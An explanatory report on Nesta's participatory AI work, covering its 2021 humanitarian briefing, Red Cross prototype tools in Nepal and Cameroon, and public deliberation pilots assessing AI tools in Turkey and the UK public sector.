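# Nesta's work on participatory AI, from its humanitarian briefing to public assessment of AI tools

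## What is participatory AI, and what did Nesta's 2021 briefing propose?

Participatory AI is the practice of involving people other than technology developers in creating, evaluating or overseeing an AI system. Some are frontline users, such as nurses or Red Cross volunteers, who work with the tool directly. Others belong to an affected community, meaning that the system's outputs may change their lives even if they never use it. Their involvement can range from labelling a batch of photographs to choosing the problem and deciding when to switch the system off.

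Nesta, a UK innovation foundation, has worked on participatory AI since about 2020 through its Centre for Collective Intelligence. Collective intelligence is Nesta's name for combining many people's knowledge, often with data and technology, to solve a problem. Nesta's March 2020 report, *The Future of Minds and Machines*, is mostly about how AI can help groups do this. Wefarm, for example, uses language software to pass a farmer's text message to the other farmers best able to answer it. One chapter instead discusses how groups could improve AI. People can record speech in languages that commercial datasets cover poorly, help set research questions, or audit an algorithm after its release. Nesta argued that communities likely to be affected by AI should take part in these audits. It also complained that public consultations had mostly dealt with abstract ethics or the decisions AI systems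 make, and had not covered the earlier stages of development.

The method underlying participatory AI, participatory design, began in Scandinavia in the 1970s. According to *Power to the People?* (2022), a review of participatory AI, researchers there wanted workplace democracy, meaning structured consultation that would give workers more control over wages and the allocation of tasks. New technology threatened both, so workers needed a say in how it was introduced. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) dates the method's beginnings to the 1960s but describes the same principle, that researchers and users share control over what a technology becomes.

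### The humanitarian problem

In September 2021 the centre applied this tradition to emergency aid in a briefing paper, *Participatory AI for humanitarian innovation*, by Aleks Berditchevskaia, Eirini Malliaraki and Kathy Peach. The UK Humanitarian Innovation Hub paid for it with money from the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. The paper was groundwork for a year-long project with the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies, and that project later built prototype tools in Nepal and Cameroon. Nesta also meant the paper as a guide for anyone developing or funding AI in the humanitarian sector.

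At the World Humanitarian Summit in 2016, donors and aid agencies agreed the Grand Bargain, which committed them to a "participation revolution" in which they would listen more to affected communities. The agreement also emphasised localisation, which means shifting money and decisions towards local organisations and communities. By the end of 2020, more than a third of the signatories had missed the target of allocating 25 per cent of funding locally. Elrha, the humanitarian research and innovation organisation that hosts the hub, found that only 33 per cent of innovation projects had consulted members of affected communities while developing an output, compared with 57 per cent of research projects. Consultation is a limited form of participation, and these figures don't show whether projects acted on what people told them.

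AI threatened to widen the gap. Low data literacy and unreliable infrastructure already made it harder for communities to take part in digital projects, and deep learning added models whose outputs even the responsible officials could not easily explain. Peach and Berditchevskaia (2022) pointed out in *Local communities should be part of designing humanitarian AI* that large organisations mostly built the tools for themselves. Nesta hoped that participation would reduce the risks by producing less biased data and by letting communities help design the tools and judge how well they worked. The wider promise of 2016 has been only partly kept. In *Exploring the perspectives and practices of humanitarian actors towards the Participation Revolution*, Benson, Lakeberg and Brand looked at digital health projects in humanitarian crises and found modest progress, but affected people's influence was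 still limited in breadth and depth.

### The pipeline and the four levels

Nesta's framework divides the making of an AI system into a pipeline of four stages and sets out what participants can do at each.

| Stage | What participants can do | A project Nesta cited |
|---|---|---|
| Problem selection | Define the problem together with the technical team, so that the tool meets a local need | Sepsis Watch, a hospital tool that predicts which patients will develop sepsis |
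| Data collection and curation | Suggest relevant data from experience, guide what the team collects, build datasets on neglected subjects, agree rules for governing data | Masakhane, a network of researchers and volunteers working on African languages |
| Algorithm development | Search for the model's blind spots; say what a fair result would be | CATS4ML, a crowdsourcing contest for images that standard training data miss |
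| Deployment and oversight | Report errors, audit the system, use complaint mechanisms, take part in long-term governance | ORES, Wikipedia's service for scoring edits |

According to Nesta, no single system needs all of these, and some may use only one or two. The briefing describes how far the involvement goes using a scale from citizen science research: consultation, contribution, collaboration and co-creation.

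Consultation covers input from outside the core development work, with no guarantee that it will affect the system. Examples include a citizens' panel on facial recognition and the fieldwork behind Project Jetson, a forecasting tool from the UN refugee agency. In 2017 aid workers at Dollo Ado in Ethiopia asked the agency's innovation service to help them predict the arrival of displaced people from Somalia. At times, as many as 2,000 Somalis a day had been reaching neighbouring countries, often with little warning. The technical team spent months at Dollo Ado interviewing aid workers and refugees, and chose ten core variables for its first model. These included the market price of goats, which came up in the interviews and turned out to move with displacement. The refugees' knowledge therefore shaped the model, but Nesta warned that people who take part in such research may not realise that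 their answers will feed an algorithm.

Contribution means doing a time-limited task that development needs, such as labelling data. When Hurricane Dorian struck the Bahamas in 2019, the Qatar Computing Research Institute ran a system that sorted social media images for signs of damage. Over two weeks it tagged about 160,000 images as relevant, of which roughly 26,000 showed some damage. Volunteers from the Montgomery County Community Emergency Response Team checked the images that the system had ranked as showing severe or mild damage. They first decided whether there was any damage, then graded it on a fixed scale. Their corrections showed that the classifier did badly with pictures taken from far away, in poor light or at low resolution, and provided a labelled dataset for retraining. Nesta calls the volunteers local responders, though Montgomery County is in the United States. They were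 expert users of damage reports, and Bahamians had no role in the exercise beyond any pictures they had posted.

At the collaboration level, participants work with the technical team at several points in the pipeline and can question the model and shape the features it uses. In co-creation, they also help start and oversee the project, and stay involved throughout.

### Collaboration: an algorithm for sharing out food

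Nesta's example of collaboration is WeBuildAI, a project that Lee and colleagues ran with 412 Food Rescue. This American non-profit collects surplus food from shops and canteens, and volunteers drive it to charities. On a busy day, each of its dispatchers matched more than 100 donations to charities by hand, and they tended to choose whatever was convenient. A fifth of the charities received 70 per cent of the donations. Sending food to the nearest charity saves volunteers' time, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so the poorest neighbourhoods can get less.

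Over a year, Lee and colleagues had 23 participants build the matching algorithm: three staff members, eight people from recipient charities, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors. The researchers picked eight factors that people had often mentioned in earlier interviews and that had reliable data, including travel time, the poverty rate of the charity's neighbourhood and weeks since its last donation.

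Each participant then trained a model of their own judgement. In a one-hour session, they looked at 40 to 50 pairs of invented charities and chose which in each pair should get the food. The software used these choices to estimate how much each factor mattered to that person. Participant *i*'s model scores a possible recipient as μᵢ(x) = βᵢ · x, where x holds the recipient's values on the factors and βᵢ holds the participant's weights. The method allows for inconsistency by treating each choice as a noisy comparison of two scores. Fifteen participants also wrote an explicit rule that gave points to each factor, and later compared it with the learned model without being told which was which. Ten preferred the learned model and five preferred their own rule.

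The models then vote on their owners' behalf. For every donation, each model ranks all the eligible charities. The Borda rule gives the charity in position *k* out of *m* a score of *m* − *k* points, then adds up each charity's points across the models. If one model ranks three charities a, b, c and another ranks them b, c, a, then a gets 2 + 0 points, b gets 1 + 2 and c gets 0 + 1, so b comes first. A dispatcher sees the top twelve, with an explanation of how each group ranked them, and makes the final choice.

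The votes carry unequal weight. All but one of the participants thought that a group's influence should depend on its role, and the researchers averaged the shares they proposed. Staff received 46 per cent of the vote, charities 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. The researchers split each share evenly within its group, so each of the three employees' models had about 15 votes out of 100, and each of the eight charities' models had three. Nesta mentions the higher weighting for staff but does not explain where it came from. Thirteen of the 15 people who gave a view put staff first, because staff ran the operation and knew all of it. That makes the weighting easier to defend, but it also shows that a participatory process can reinforce the position of whoever was already in charge.

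*WeBuildAI* reports a simulation using 1,760 past donations. On the Gini index, where 0 means that every charity receives the same number of donations and 100 means that one receives them all, the dispatchers' choices scored 68 and the algorithm's 42. The algorithm also sent more food to poorer neighbourhoods and shortened the median trip from 6.15 miles to 5.5. The researchers compared it only with dispatchers and with random allocation. They did not test a version designed by engineers alone, which might have spread the food just as widely, so the simulation does not show how much of the improvement came from participation.

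The interviews are better evidence of the effects of participation itself. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but found that many gave as much weight to need. But one volunteer trusted the organisation less after seeing how little its staff cared about the factors she thought most important, such as poverty and access to food.

The people who ate the donated food had no models of their own. Lee and colleagues explained that these people generally did not know how the food reached them, and that 412 Food Rescue, for privacy reasons, did not have their contact details. Charity staff spoke for them instead. Nesta lists "recipients of food donations" among those whose values the project represented, which is accurate for the charities but easy to misread as including the people who ate the food. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) proposes the voting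 scheme as one possible way to govern AI systems assembled from many contributors' models.

### Co-creation: Wikipedia's right to refuse

ORES, short for Objective Revision Evaluation Service, scores Wikipedia edits and articles so that volunteers can find vandalism or judge quality. English Wikipedia receives about 142,000 edits a day. Each language community can request its own models, and by the time of the briefing there were 110 models across 44 languages. Halfaker and Geiger (2019) describe the process in *ORES*. A volunteer files a request and explains how the community judges quality. Other volunteers label examples if no suitable record exists, then the engineers build a model and the community tests it.

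Engineers would have found some of the resulting changes hard to make on their own. Italian editors collected the model's false alarms and sorted them by type. One type came from the word "ha", which the software treated as English laughter but which is a form of the verb "to have" in Italian. Basque editors asked the team to stop counting category links when scoring an article. The change slightly lowered the model's accuracy statistics, which alone would have been a reason to reject it, but editors reported that the model now matched their own sense of quality better.

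Communities can also block a model, as Spanish-language Wikipedians did when they noticed results that did not fit their standards. According to Nesta, they crowdsourced an audit and agreed by consensus to block the model until it was fixed. This is the briefing's clearest case of participants overruling a system. But the volunteers already had the authority to do so, because the Wikimedia Foundation has the unusual arrangement of owning the servers while leaving editorial decisions to them. Refugees whose movements a UN model predicts start with no such authority.

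### Five questions, and a standard to test them against

For organisations planning a project of their own, Nesta put forward five design questions:

1. Who defines the process and what counts as success? If developers alone set the terms, participation may become extractive or a performance.
2. Whose participation is required? Open invitations attract motivated people, so organisers must also work to reach those who would otherwise be missing, including women, disabled people and ethnic minorities.
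3. What is the intent behind participation? Improving a model's accuracy calls for different methods and less time than building trust or giving people power over the result.
4. How will participants be rewarded? Recognition, new skills or money may each be appropriate, and organisers should offset the costs of taking part.
5. What is the process for closing the project? Participants need to hear what came of their work, and somebody has to decide what happens to the data.

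The briefing ties these choices to the Core Humanitarian Standard, a set of commitments on the quality and accountability of aid. One commitment is that humanitarian action should leave people better prepared and less at risk, and should not harm them. AI can breach this commitment when gaps in the training data, or a poor choice of variables, lead a model to discriminate against people who already face persecution. Nesta proposes establishing what a fair outcome would be before relying on the model. Affected communities would say which notions of fairness matter most to them, and frontline experts would help developers find and document faults in the data. The briefing cites WeBuildAI as an example of how to involve communities. WeBuildAI does show how to gather views on fairness, but the hungry households had no vote in it, so it doesn't show that an aid organisation can gather those views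 from the people most at risk.

### What Nesta conceded

Nesta based the framework on a rapid review of published literature and existing projects, six of which it examined in detail. Most projects it found involved people in only one part of development. It found little real-world evidence that participation had helped to settle conflicts between groups with competing interests, and almost no cases in which the people directly affected by a system had co-created the model at any stage. Co-creation usually involved a technical team and frontline users. In Sepsis Watch, for instance, doctors and nurses defined the problem, chose the data and tested early versions, but patients are not listed as participants.

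A project in Zimbabwe comes closest to being an exception. The Muonde Trust, a community research organisation in the district of Mazvihwa, worked with foreign researchers on a computer simulation of how farmers and herders use land. The trust and the researchers set the goals together, and the trust supplied three decades of its own data. It then used the simulation in workshops with the local chief and village heads, which led to a policy allowing farmers to reuse fallow fields. The trust's staff were co-creators. The villagers' role is harder to classify, because Nesta describes it as collaboration in its overview and as contribution in its detailed account. The levels are useful for planning, but two readers could evidently grade the same project differently.

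Co-creation is also slow, taking two and a half to five years from start to finish according to Nesta. Sepsis Watch fits the lower end of that range and the Zimbabwean simulation the upper end. ORES, which Nesta also classes as co-creation, needed only months for each model, presumably because the software and the volunteer communities already existed. Few relief operations could wait years for a tool, and few have such a community to call on.

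Berditchevskaia and her two co-authors accepted that a higher level of participation does not guarantee more power, because the four levels describe tasks, time and resources and on their own reveal little about who holds control. They thought participation could be worthwhile at any level provided that contributions could change the outcome. They added that organisations often use the word to legitimise decisions they have already made, an objection that critics have since taken much further. Participation would not be enough, they wrote, without regulation, better protection of privacy, data literacy and working infrastructure. Two years later, *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) still found no shared ethos among projects described as participatory. For their own trials with the Red Cross, the three expected the main difficulty to be a shortage of good practice to copy and of evidence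 about which methods work.

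## What happened when the approach was tried with the Red Cross in Nepal and Cameroon?

Between April 2021 and May 2022, Nesta worked with the Red Cross societies of Nepal and Cameroon to build two prototype AI tools. One predicts which household goods families in Nepal will need after a flood. The other helps volunteers in Cameroon answer rumours about COVID-19. Nesta's other partners were Open Lab at Newcastle University and the Solferino Academy, which promotes innovation within the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC). The main account of the work is Nesta's *Localising AI for crisis response*, published in July 2022.

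The partners called their method collective crisis intelligence, which combines information from affected communities and frontline responders with AI to prepare for or respond to crises. They wanted local organisations to be the users. Peach and Berditchevskaia report that Nesta had reviewed existing humanitarian tools and found that, even among models trained on local data or insights, fewer than a third were intended for local organisations or affected people.

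The first five months were mostly research, including work on the briefing paper. The teams chose the two problems in August and September 2021 and did the rest of the design and modelling between January and April 2022, partly online because of the pandemic. Elrha's *Collective Crisis Intelligence for Frontline Responders* names three fellows who joined the project: the data scientists Saurav Poudel and Pius Ngwa, and Princewill Achem Nkongho, an evaluation specialist who worked with the Cameroon Red Cross. Nesta classed both trials as collaboration, the third of its four levels.

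### Nepal: predicting which relief items families need

After a disaster, the Nepal Red Cross hands out standard packages of non-food relief items, such as tarpaulins, blankets, saris, cooking utensils, buckets and rope. For years, people had told it that the packages did not always meet their needs, and its staff chose to work on this problem. The resulting tool, NFRI-Predict, takes details of one or more households and estimates how likely each household is to consider each item essential. Headquarters and district staff could use the estimates to decide what to stockpile before a flood, or how to share out limited supplies after one.

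The Red Cross had never collected data on these preferences on a large scale, so its volunteers ran a survey. *CCI Nepal* (2022), the project's code repository, records 3,265 responses from two flood-prone districts, Sindhupalchok in the hills and Mahottari on the plains. The volunteers sampled households at random but kept an even split between male and female respondents. They asked respondents about their households, then asked them to imagine a flood and say how important each relief item would be. Finally, they asked for suggestions of items missing from the packages.

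Two models were trained on answers to the first two parts, one for shelter items (housing and clothing) and one for health and sanitary items, which the Red Cross calls "wash". Both use logistic regression. For each item, the method multiplies every household characteristic by a weight learned from the survey, adds up the results and converts the total, *z*, into a probability using the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Nesta chose logistic regression because it is easier to interpret than more complex methods.

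The suggestions for new items went into a separate analysis, so NFRI-Predict covers only items the Red Cross already distributes. That analysis may have addressed the original complaint more directly than the tool did.

Workshops in Kathmandu and three districts brought together headquarters staff, district staff and volunteers, local officials and residents, some of whom had received relief items before. Participants helped decide which household characteristics the model should use and how to judge the tool, and they tried out its screens. IFRC Solferino Academy's *Collective Crisis Intelligence* (2022), written with the two Red Cross societies, says more than 1,000 people took part in workshops in Nepal. Nesta's counts total fewer than 200, so the larger figure may include people who only answered the survey.

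The clearest result of the workshops was that the team removed ethnicity from the model's inputs. Nesta attributes the decision to local preferences and says the new version was equally accurate. The final inputs were household size, the share of members who were not male, the share who earned an income, whether there were children under five or people with health difficulties, the material of the house, and the district. The prototype screen pictured in Nesta's report still has a field for ethnicity, perhaps because the design predates the decision.

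Nesta checked how well the model performed without ethnicity data, comparing results by ethnicity, gender and location. The model was worse at predicting the clothing preferences of two ethnic groups who live mainly in Sindhupalchok. A model without ethnicity data cannot distinguish between households that differ only in ethnicity, even if they want different clothes, and its overall score can stay the same while its predictions for a small group get worse. The residents and staff may have had good reasons for not wanting ethnicity to influence aid, but excluding it did not settle whether the predictions were fair. Nesta recommended trying other modelling approaches before anyone put the tool into service.

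### How a high score can mislead

Nesta reported F1 scores of 0.91 for wash items and 0.86 for shelter items, on a scale from 0 to 1. F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of the model's "essential" predictions that match what respondents said. Recall is the share of respondents' "essential" answers that the model correctly predicted. The formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

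If households give 100 answers and 80 of them are "essential", a program that predicts "essential" whatever the household has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1. Its F1 score is 1.6 ÷ 1.8, or about 0.89, even though it gets all 20 of the other answers wrong. The score is so high because F1 doesn't count correct predictions of "not essential".

NFRI-Predict had a milder form of this fault. Many respondents had called most items essential, and the model's most common error was to predict that an item was essential when it wasn't. Nesta disclosed this and considered it less harmful than other errors, because the Red Cross already treats every item as essential. But to improve on that practice, a tool has to identify which items a household can do without, and NFRI-Predict was weakest at this. Nesta's main report does not give the score an "always essential" rule would have achieved on the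 same survey, so it is hard to tell how much the model had learned.

### Cameroon: answering rumours by text message

Red Cross volunteers in Cameroon used photocopied forms to record the rumours they heard. The Red Cross then typed up the contents and sent them to an IFRC database. Volunteers called the process cumbersome, inefficient and costly.

With Report and Respond, a volunteer would instead send the rumour as a text message in French. A classification model matches the message to one of eight categories that the Cameroon Red Cross had chosen as priorities, such as the belief that some people or institutions are making money from the disease. The volunteer then receives the guidance that staff have prepared for that category, to use in the conversation. A second algorithm groups new rumours by meaning, so that staff can spot new topics and write responses to them. The project tested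 these parts separately and never ran the whole service.

The training data came from community feedback that the IFRC already held. Red Cross staff checked the labels on 530 comments from three of the eight categories. At least two reviewers judged 130 of the labels to be wrong, and the team used the remaining 400 comments for training. Eleven volunteers then tried a simpler version of the task for the other categories, working remotely on their phones after a short briefing. In a random check of their work, 40 of 50 samples had the wrong label. Red Cross staff suspected boredom or technical trouble, and Nesta thought the volunteers might have misunderstood the purpose. At a later workshop, with facilitators in the room, volunteers helped check by hand how the second algorithm had grouped comments. On average, 92 per cent of the comments in a group had a similar meaning.

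Staff also helped find a fault in the classification model. Five members of the communications team each wrote one to three new rumours per category. The model's F1 score was 0.86 on the original test data from Cameroon but 0.75 on the staff's rumours. Several of these were closer to natural speech and covered more than one subject. Someone might say, for example, that masks don't work and that officials are getting rich from them. The model was supposed to give these rumours several labels but usually gave only one, so a volunteer might receive an answer to only half of what the person had said. Staff told the developers that multiple labels were important, but the fix needed more training data and was left for a future version.

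This is the trials' best example of participants' knowledge exposing a weakness. But Nesta traced the fault to the training data, which contained few rumours with more than one label, and a data scientist could have noticed that without a workshop. Feedback from the Democratic Republic of Congo produced a similar fall in the score, to 0.74. Accuracy also varied widely between categories, at 91.7 per cent for beliefs about people profiting from the disease but only 58 per cent for the belief that the disease exists. The model was also worse at classifying some kinds of feedback from men. Nesta could not check for differences by age or location because the data were too incomplete.

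Nesta's *Putting the power of AI into local hands* says Red Cross volunteers found the fault, as do Peach and Berditchevskaia, but the earlier full report clearly describes an exercise with staff. This matters because the volunteers were the intended users and were closer to the public than staff were. The workshops in Cameroon were for staff and volunteers only. Other members of the affected community contributed through comments the Red Cross had already collected.

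### How staff and volunteers rated the tools

In both countries, small groups used a scale of 1 to 5 to score current practice and then to score the same work as they imagined it with the new tool.

| | NFRI-Predict | Report and Respond |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave the ratings | 22 headquarters staff in eight groups | 17 volunteers in six groups |
| Faster response | Five of eight groups favoured the tool | All six groups favoured the tool |
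| Better match with people's needs | Six of eight | Five of six |
| Better at serving the most vulnerable | Six of eight | Not among the criteria |

Nesta calls the second criterion in Nepal "accuracy", meaning how well staff thought aid would match needs, which is separate from the F1 score. Staff thought the tool would be most useful for preparing for a crisis.

The 14 groups gave encouraging opinions, but none of their members had used the tools in a real emergency. Some workshop facilitators belonged to the organisations developing the tools, which may have discouraged criticism. The ratings compare each tool with existing practice, and nobody built a version without participation, so the results can't separate the value of involving people from the appeal of replacing photocopied forms with a text message.

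The same problem affects the findings on trust. Nesta says in its summary that most staff and volunteers in both countries trusted the tools more than current practice. The detailed result from Cameroon is slightly weaker, because five of six groups rated the tool equal to or higher than current practice. All 24 volunteers at the evaluation workshops there, including some who did not fully understand how the tool worked, agreed that people should trust computers to help them understand community feedback. Nesta accepts that more research is needed to establish what produced the trust.

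A Red Cross worker in Mustang, a mountain district of Nepal, reasoned that because the people affected had been involved, "it gives the true and correct information so we trust it". Participation can't guarantee that the information is correct, and NFRI-Predict had known faults. Staff in Mustang rated the tool above current practice for speed, accuracy and helping the most vulnerable, but would use it only if the developers retrained it on data from their own district. This was a sensible condition, because the survey had not covered any mountain district. The model's only information about location was a variable set to 1 for Sindhupalchok and 0 for Mahottari, so it would have had to treat a family in Mustang as if they lived in one of those two places. Nesta made data from a mountain district a priority for future work.

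Nesta also concluded that participation can lead to better-performing models, but none of its examples includes a measured improvement. Removing ethnicity left accuracy unchanged, and the fault in Cameroon remained. Correcting labels probably helped, but the main report does not compare models trained with and without the corrections. Neither trial covered deployment and oversight, the last stage of Nesta's pipeline, so neither could test whether a community could report errors, obtain a remedy or have a tool switched off. After later workshops in Antakya, Turkey, Nesta cited the trials as evidence that communities can take part in complex decisions about technology, a narrower claim that the trials do support.

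### "Good enough" tools and practical obstacles

Participants in both countries worried less about the limits of AI than its critics do. They were willing to use a tool beyond its intended scope as long as it was "good enough" and improved on current practice. Nesta saw a conflict between the standards that technologists, mostly in richer countries, set for responsible AI and the choices facing people who run relief operations. The participants' view was reasonable, since rejecting an imperfect tool would leave families with the relief packages they already complained about. But much of the evidence comes from people who would operate the tools, not from the households that could go without blankets if NFRI-Predict wrongly classed them as unnecessary. The condition set in Mustang also shows that local staff did not accept every limitation.

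Data caused much of the practical difficulty. Most community datasets held by humanitarian organisations were small, larger ones could have unreliable labels, and public data had gaps or lacked detail. Local staff knew of other datasets and models that might have helped but couldn't say what they contained or how they worked, because earlier documentation was poor. Negotiating access took months.

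The partnership also took time to work. Local Red Cross societies usually deliver programmes that others have designed, but Nesta wanted them to help set the agenda. Long contract negotiations and misunderstandings about these roles delayed the project and frustrated everyone. The team had to invent most of its activities for explaining AI, then struggled to turn people's comments into changes to a model. It also found few digital tools that worked well in places with limited technology. Technical problems with the prototypes sometimes outweighed the benefit of showing them to people.

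Nesta's recommendations follow from these problems:

- Technologists should develop AI methods that can work with sparse or poorly labelled data, and open-source tools for participation in places with limited technology.
- The humanitarian sector should build open datasets that local responders need, and document existing data and models.
- Local organisations need wider data skills and fellows who work inside them.
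- Projects should allow time for partners to agree on their roles, and offer simple guides and training for running participatory activities.
- At a minimum, humanitarian technology projects should have to show how affected communities took part in development and oversight.

Nesta said the project had proved it was possible to build AI with local data, talent and infrastructure. The claim is stronger for data and talent than for infrastructure. The Cameroon Red Cross had no permanent staff who could develop AI models and lacked the systems to process and maintain datasets, which Nesta called a major barrier. For Nepal, under the instructions in *CCI Nepal*, authorised users fetch the survey data from Nesta's cloud storage, and Nesta's data team maintained the code. The two Red Cross societies and IFRC Solferino Academy listed data ownership among the questions they still had to explore.

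### Did the Red Cross go on to use the tools?

Neither tool was ready for use when the project ended. In June 2022, the Nepal Red Cross said it would adopt most of the project's recommendations and include them in a forthcoming manual on relief items. It was also interested in a tool for predicting demand for blood. The Cameroon Red Cross said it was working to bring the method into other projects.

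The partners' later accounts contain no sign that either society put its tool into operation. IFRC's *RCRC Data Science*, a catalogue of data projects across the Red Cross movement, lists both tools as available code and mentions no deployment. Elrha's page describes the project as closed and refers only to prototypes. These sources might have missed a small local trial, but Nesta's later work on the subject would probably have mentioned regular use.

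Nesta's *AI can change the humanitarian sector* argues that such tools rarely spread because of competition between agencies, a limited capacity to use AI responsibly and the failure of innovations to grow beyond their first trials. Between September and December 2024, Nesta and its partners designed an accelerator programme for the Philippines in which organisations would choose a shared problem and promise in advance to adopt the solution if it met agreed criteria. Nineteen networks representing more than 1,600 non-governmental organisations signed up and chose the lack of good data on communities' needs. Nesta had a costed plan but was still looking for funders to pay for the first trial.

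## How does Nesta now ask the public whether an AI tool should be used?

In its later projects, Nesta starts with an existing tool and asks people whether an organisation should use it, and on what conditions. Nesta attributes this change to foundation models, the general-purpose systems that a handful of companies build and that most other AI tools now rely on. Residents and staff in Nepal could remove ethnicity from a small regression model, but they would have had no such influence over GPT-4o, the OpenAI model on which both of Nesta's UK test cases mainly ran. Outsiders can still influence whether and how an organisation deploys the finished tool. Deployment is the last stage of Nesta's pipeline, and the Red Cross trials never reached it.

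Specialists call this kind of work AI assurance, which means checking an AI system and reporting the results so that others can decide whether to trust it. Nesta wanted the checks to cover both how well a tool works and whether the public accepts its risks.

### The AI Safety Label and the Antakya workshops

Nesta first tried the idea on humanitarian tools. It began designing the AI Safety Label in August 2024. The label, described in Nesta's *How to manage AI risks*, had three parts: a technical review of the tool, an assessment of the organisation's ability to use it responsibly, and feedback from the community. Something like it was needed, because in research with Sphere, which sets humanitarian standards, 57 per cent of humanitarians said their organisation had no guidance on responsible AI or that they didn't know of any.

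In November 2024 Nesta tested the community part in Antakya, a city in southern Turkey where earthquakes had reportedly destroyed more than 80 per cent of buildings the year before. The tool was the Red Cross's Automated Damage Assessment, which looks for damaged buildings in satellite images. In two workshops, 24 residents watched short animations about how damage assessment works now, how the tool would change it and what could go wrong. For example, if the tool underestimated the damage in one area, aid might go elsewhere. Between animations the residents talked in groups, questioned an expert and voted. This method, called deliberative polling, measures what people think and how their views change as they receive balanced information and discuss it.

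Ninety-two per cent of the residents were positive about using the tool in a future emergency in their area. As safeguards, they most wanted staff training and continued monitoring of the tool's effects. Like participants in the Red Cross trials, they compared the tool with existing practice, and one pointed out that people who assess damage after a large earthquake are badly affected themselves and may make mistakes. The test involved 24 people in one city, so it can show only that such a conversation is possible, which was its purpose.

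The prototype label included the residents' views, a recommendation on whether to use the tool, and the results of a technical evaluation. The Red Cross had evaluated its own tool, so the evaluation was not the independent check Nesta had in mind.

The humanitarians Nesta spoke to all wanted practical guidance and agreed that communities should be able to hold them to account. But they couldn't see their organisations signing up unless donors strongly endorsed the label or large agencies signed up first. Their caution is understandable, since the assessment takes time and may bring an unwelcome verdict, and an agency loses nothing by staying out. Nesta said it would continue the humanitarian work and extend the idea to other settings, including the UK public sector.

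### From technical assessment to label

The UK version is the AI Social Readiness process. It produces an AI Social Readiness Advisory Label, a short public summary of what a deliberating group thought of one AI tool and which safeguards it wanted. Nesta's *The AI Social Readiness process* and the reports on the two pilots describe the steps:

1. An independent AI expert assesses the tool against a standard list of risks, using information from the developer. The list covers unfair outcomes, inaccuracy, threats to privacy, lack of explainability, declining performance, deliberate manipulation and environmental cost.
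2. Nesta turns the assessment into scripts for short videos. Its own team, an AI expert and the developer review the scripts for accuracy and balance. The videos that introduce AI in general stay the same for every tool.
3. Groups of about eight people meet for three and a half hours, in person or by video call. Nesta's digital platform, Zeitgeist, plays the videos and records their answers. Participants learn about AI, then about the public service as it works today, and only then about the tool. They hold nine discussions of five to 12 minutes each.
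4. Participants answer polls throughout. They rate the seven risks for AI in general and again for the tool, after hearing what the developer is doing about them. They also choose up to three safeguards and give an overall view.
5. Nesta's researchers combine the answers and look for themes in the transcripts, partly with the help of AI.
6. Nesta publishes the label and a longer report with recommendations, to which the developer responds.

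Nesta tells public bodies to use the label alongside technical evaluations and legal checks. It sets no pass mark in its reports, but it does say that a label expires if, for example, the developer removes the human check or lets the tool start making recommendations. The public should then be asked again.

### Two pilots in 2025

The first pilot ran from 27 May to 13 June 2025 and concerned Consult, a tool for analysing responses to government consultations. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a UK government team, developed the tool. Consult finds themes in the responses, and officials decide which themes to use. According to Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?*, 144 adults took part in 18 workshops, half of them online and the rest in London, Manchester and Newcastle.

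The second, from 22 September to 5 October, was about Magic Notes, a tool made by the social enterprise Beam. It records and transcribes social workers' meetings, then drafts a summary for the social worker to correct. Nesta's *How does the public feel about social workers using AI?* covers another 18 workshops, 13 with a total of 101 members of the public and five with a total of 36 people receiving social care.

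| After discussion | Consult (144 people) | Magic Notes (101 members of the public) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive about the tool's use | 60% (18% negative) | 83% (10% negative) |
| Thought it would benefit the service | 67% (10% disagreed) | 86% (5% disagreed) |
| Valued its benefits | 71% (9% disagreed) | 87% (6% disagreed) |
| Thought benefits outweighed risks | 45% (29% disagreed) | 74% (11% disagreed) |
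| Comfortable with the level of risk | 42% (34% disagreed) | 72% (15% disagreed) |

Most people liked Consult's purpose, but fewer than half were comfortable with its risks or thought the benefits outweighed them. The headline figure of 60 per cent therefore doesn't show how much doubt there was. More than three-quarters were still concerned about manipulation after hearing i.AI's plans, and one participant thought it sounded like "something they haven't got to grips with". This concern is serious because the software has to read whatever the public sends in. Participants also asked whether the tool would understand slang and sarcasm, and many groups disliked the government's reliance on an American company. Some asked why the government was automating consultations at all instead of looking for better ways to find out what people think.

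Human oversight was the most popular safeguard, chosen by 85 per cent. Participants added that officials should check a larger share of responses by hand when the decision is more important.

i.AI said it accepted the recommendations. It promised a thorough attempt to find ways of manipulating the tool, with help from academics, and hoped to publish figures on running costs. It was already testing alternatives to OpenAI's models, but kept GPT-4o because it had performed best. On one point the acceptance was thin. Nesta had suggested involving the public in research for future versions, and i.AI replied that it would work closely with users in government and would engage the public if Consult acquired features that the public used directly. Accepting a recommendation is also easier than carrying it out, and at the time of its response i.AI was still considering how to incorporate each one.

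Magic Notes did better on every rating. Participants could see the problem it addressed, since only 13 per cent were satisfied with existing social care. They worried most about inaccuracy. A transcript might misrecord what someone with a strong accent said, and a tired social worker might not notice. One participant asked whether social workers would check the notes "If social workers are so overworked that they need this tool". People wanted spot checks by managers and clear rules for anyone who refused to be recorded. Several thought the tool unsuitable for cases involving abuse.

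Among the 36 people receiving care, 75 per cent were positive. Nesta found no statistically significant differences between their poll answers and the public's, but with so few people, the poll could only have detected a large difference. In the discussions, care users more often complained that existing notes left things out, and they wanted to test the tool or review its summaries themselves. Care users know things like this that a general sample may not, which is a reason to give them more than five of the 18 groups.

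Beam welcomed all the recommendations. It was developing further training and said it was exploring a secure website where residents could read their notes. It left it to the professional in the room to decide whether a vulnerable person can consent. It also pointed out that social workers can dictate notes after a meeting without recording anyone else's voice.

Some participants complained that nobody had consulted them sooner, since more than 100 councils were already piloting Magic Notes. Nesta included the complaint in its recommendations, advising councils to consult the public before deciding to deploy a tool.

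### A poll with a colder answer

Six weeks after the last Magic Notes session, the polling company Opinium surveyed 2,050 UK adults for Nesta. Given two opposing statements, 41 per cent leaned towards the view that AI is dangerous or unproven and should not be used in the public sector, while 29 per cent leaned towards wide adoption. Nesta's *Five essential insights for public sector managers on AI and public trust* also reports that 38 per cent supported AI in the health service and 31 per cent opposed it, but in social care more people opposed it (34 per cent) than supported it (29 per cent).

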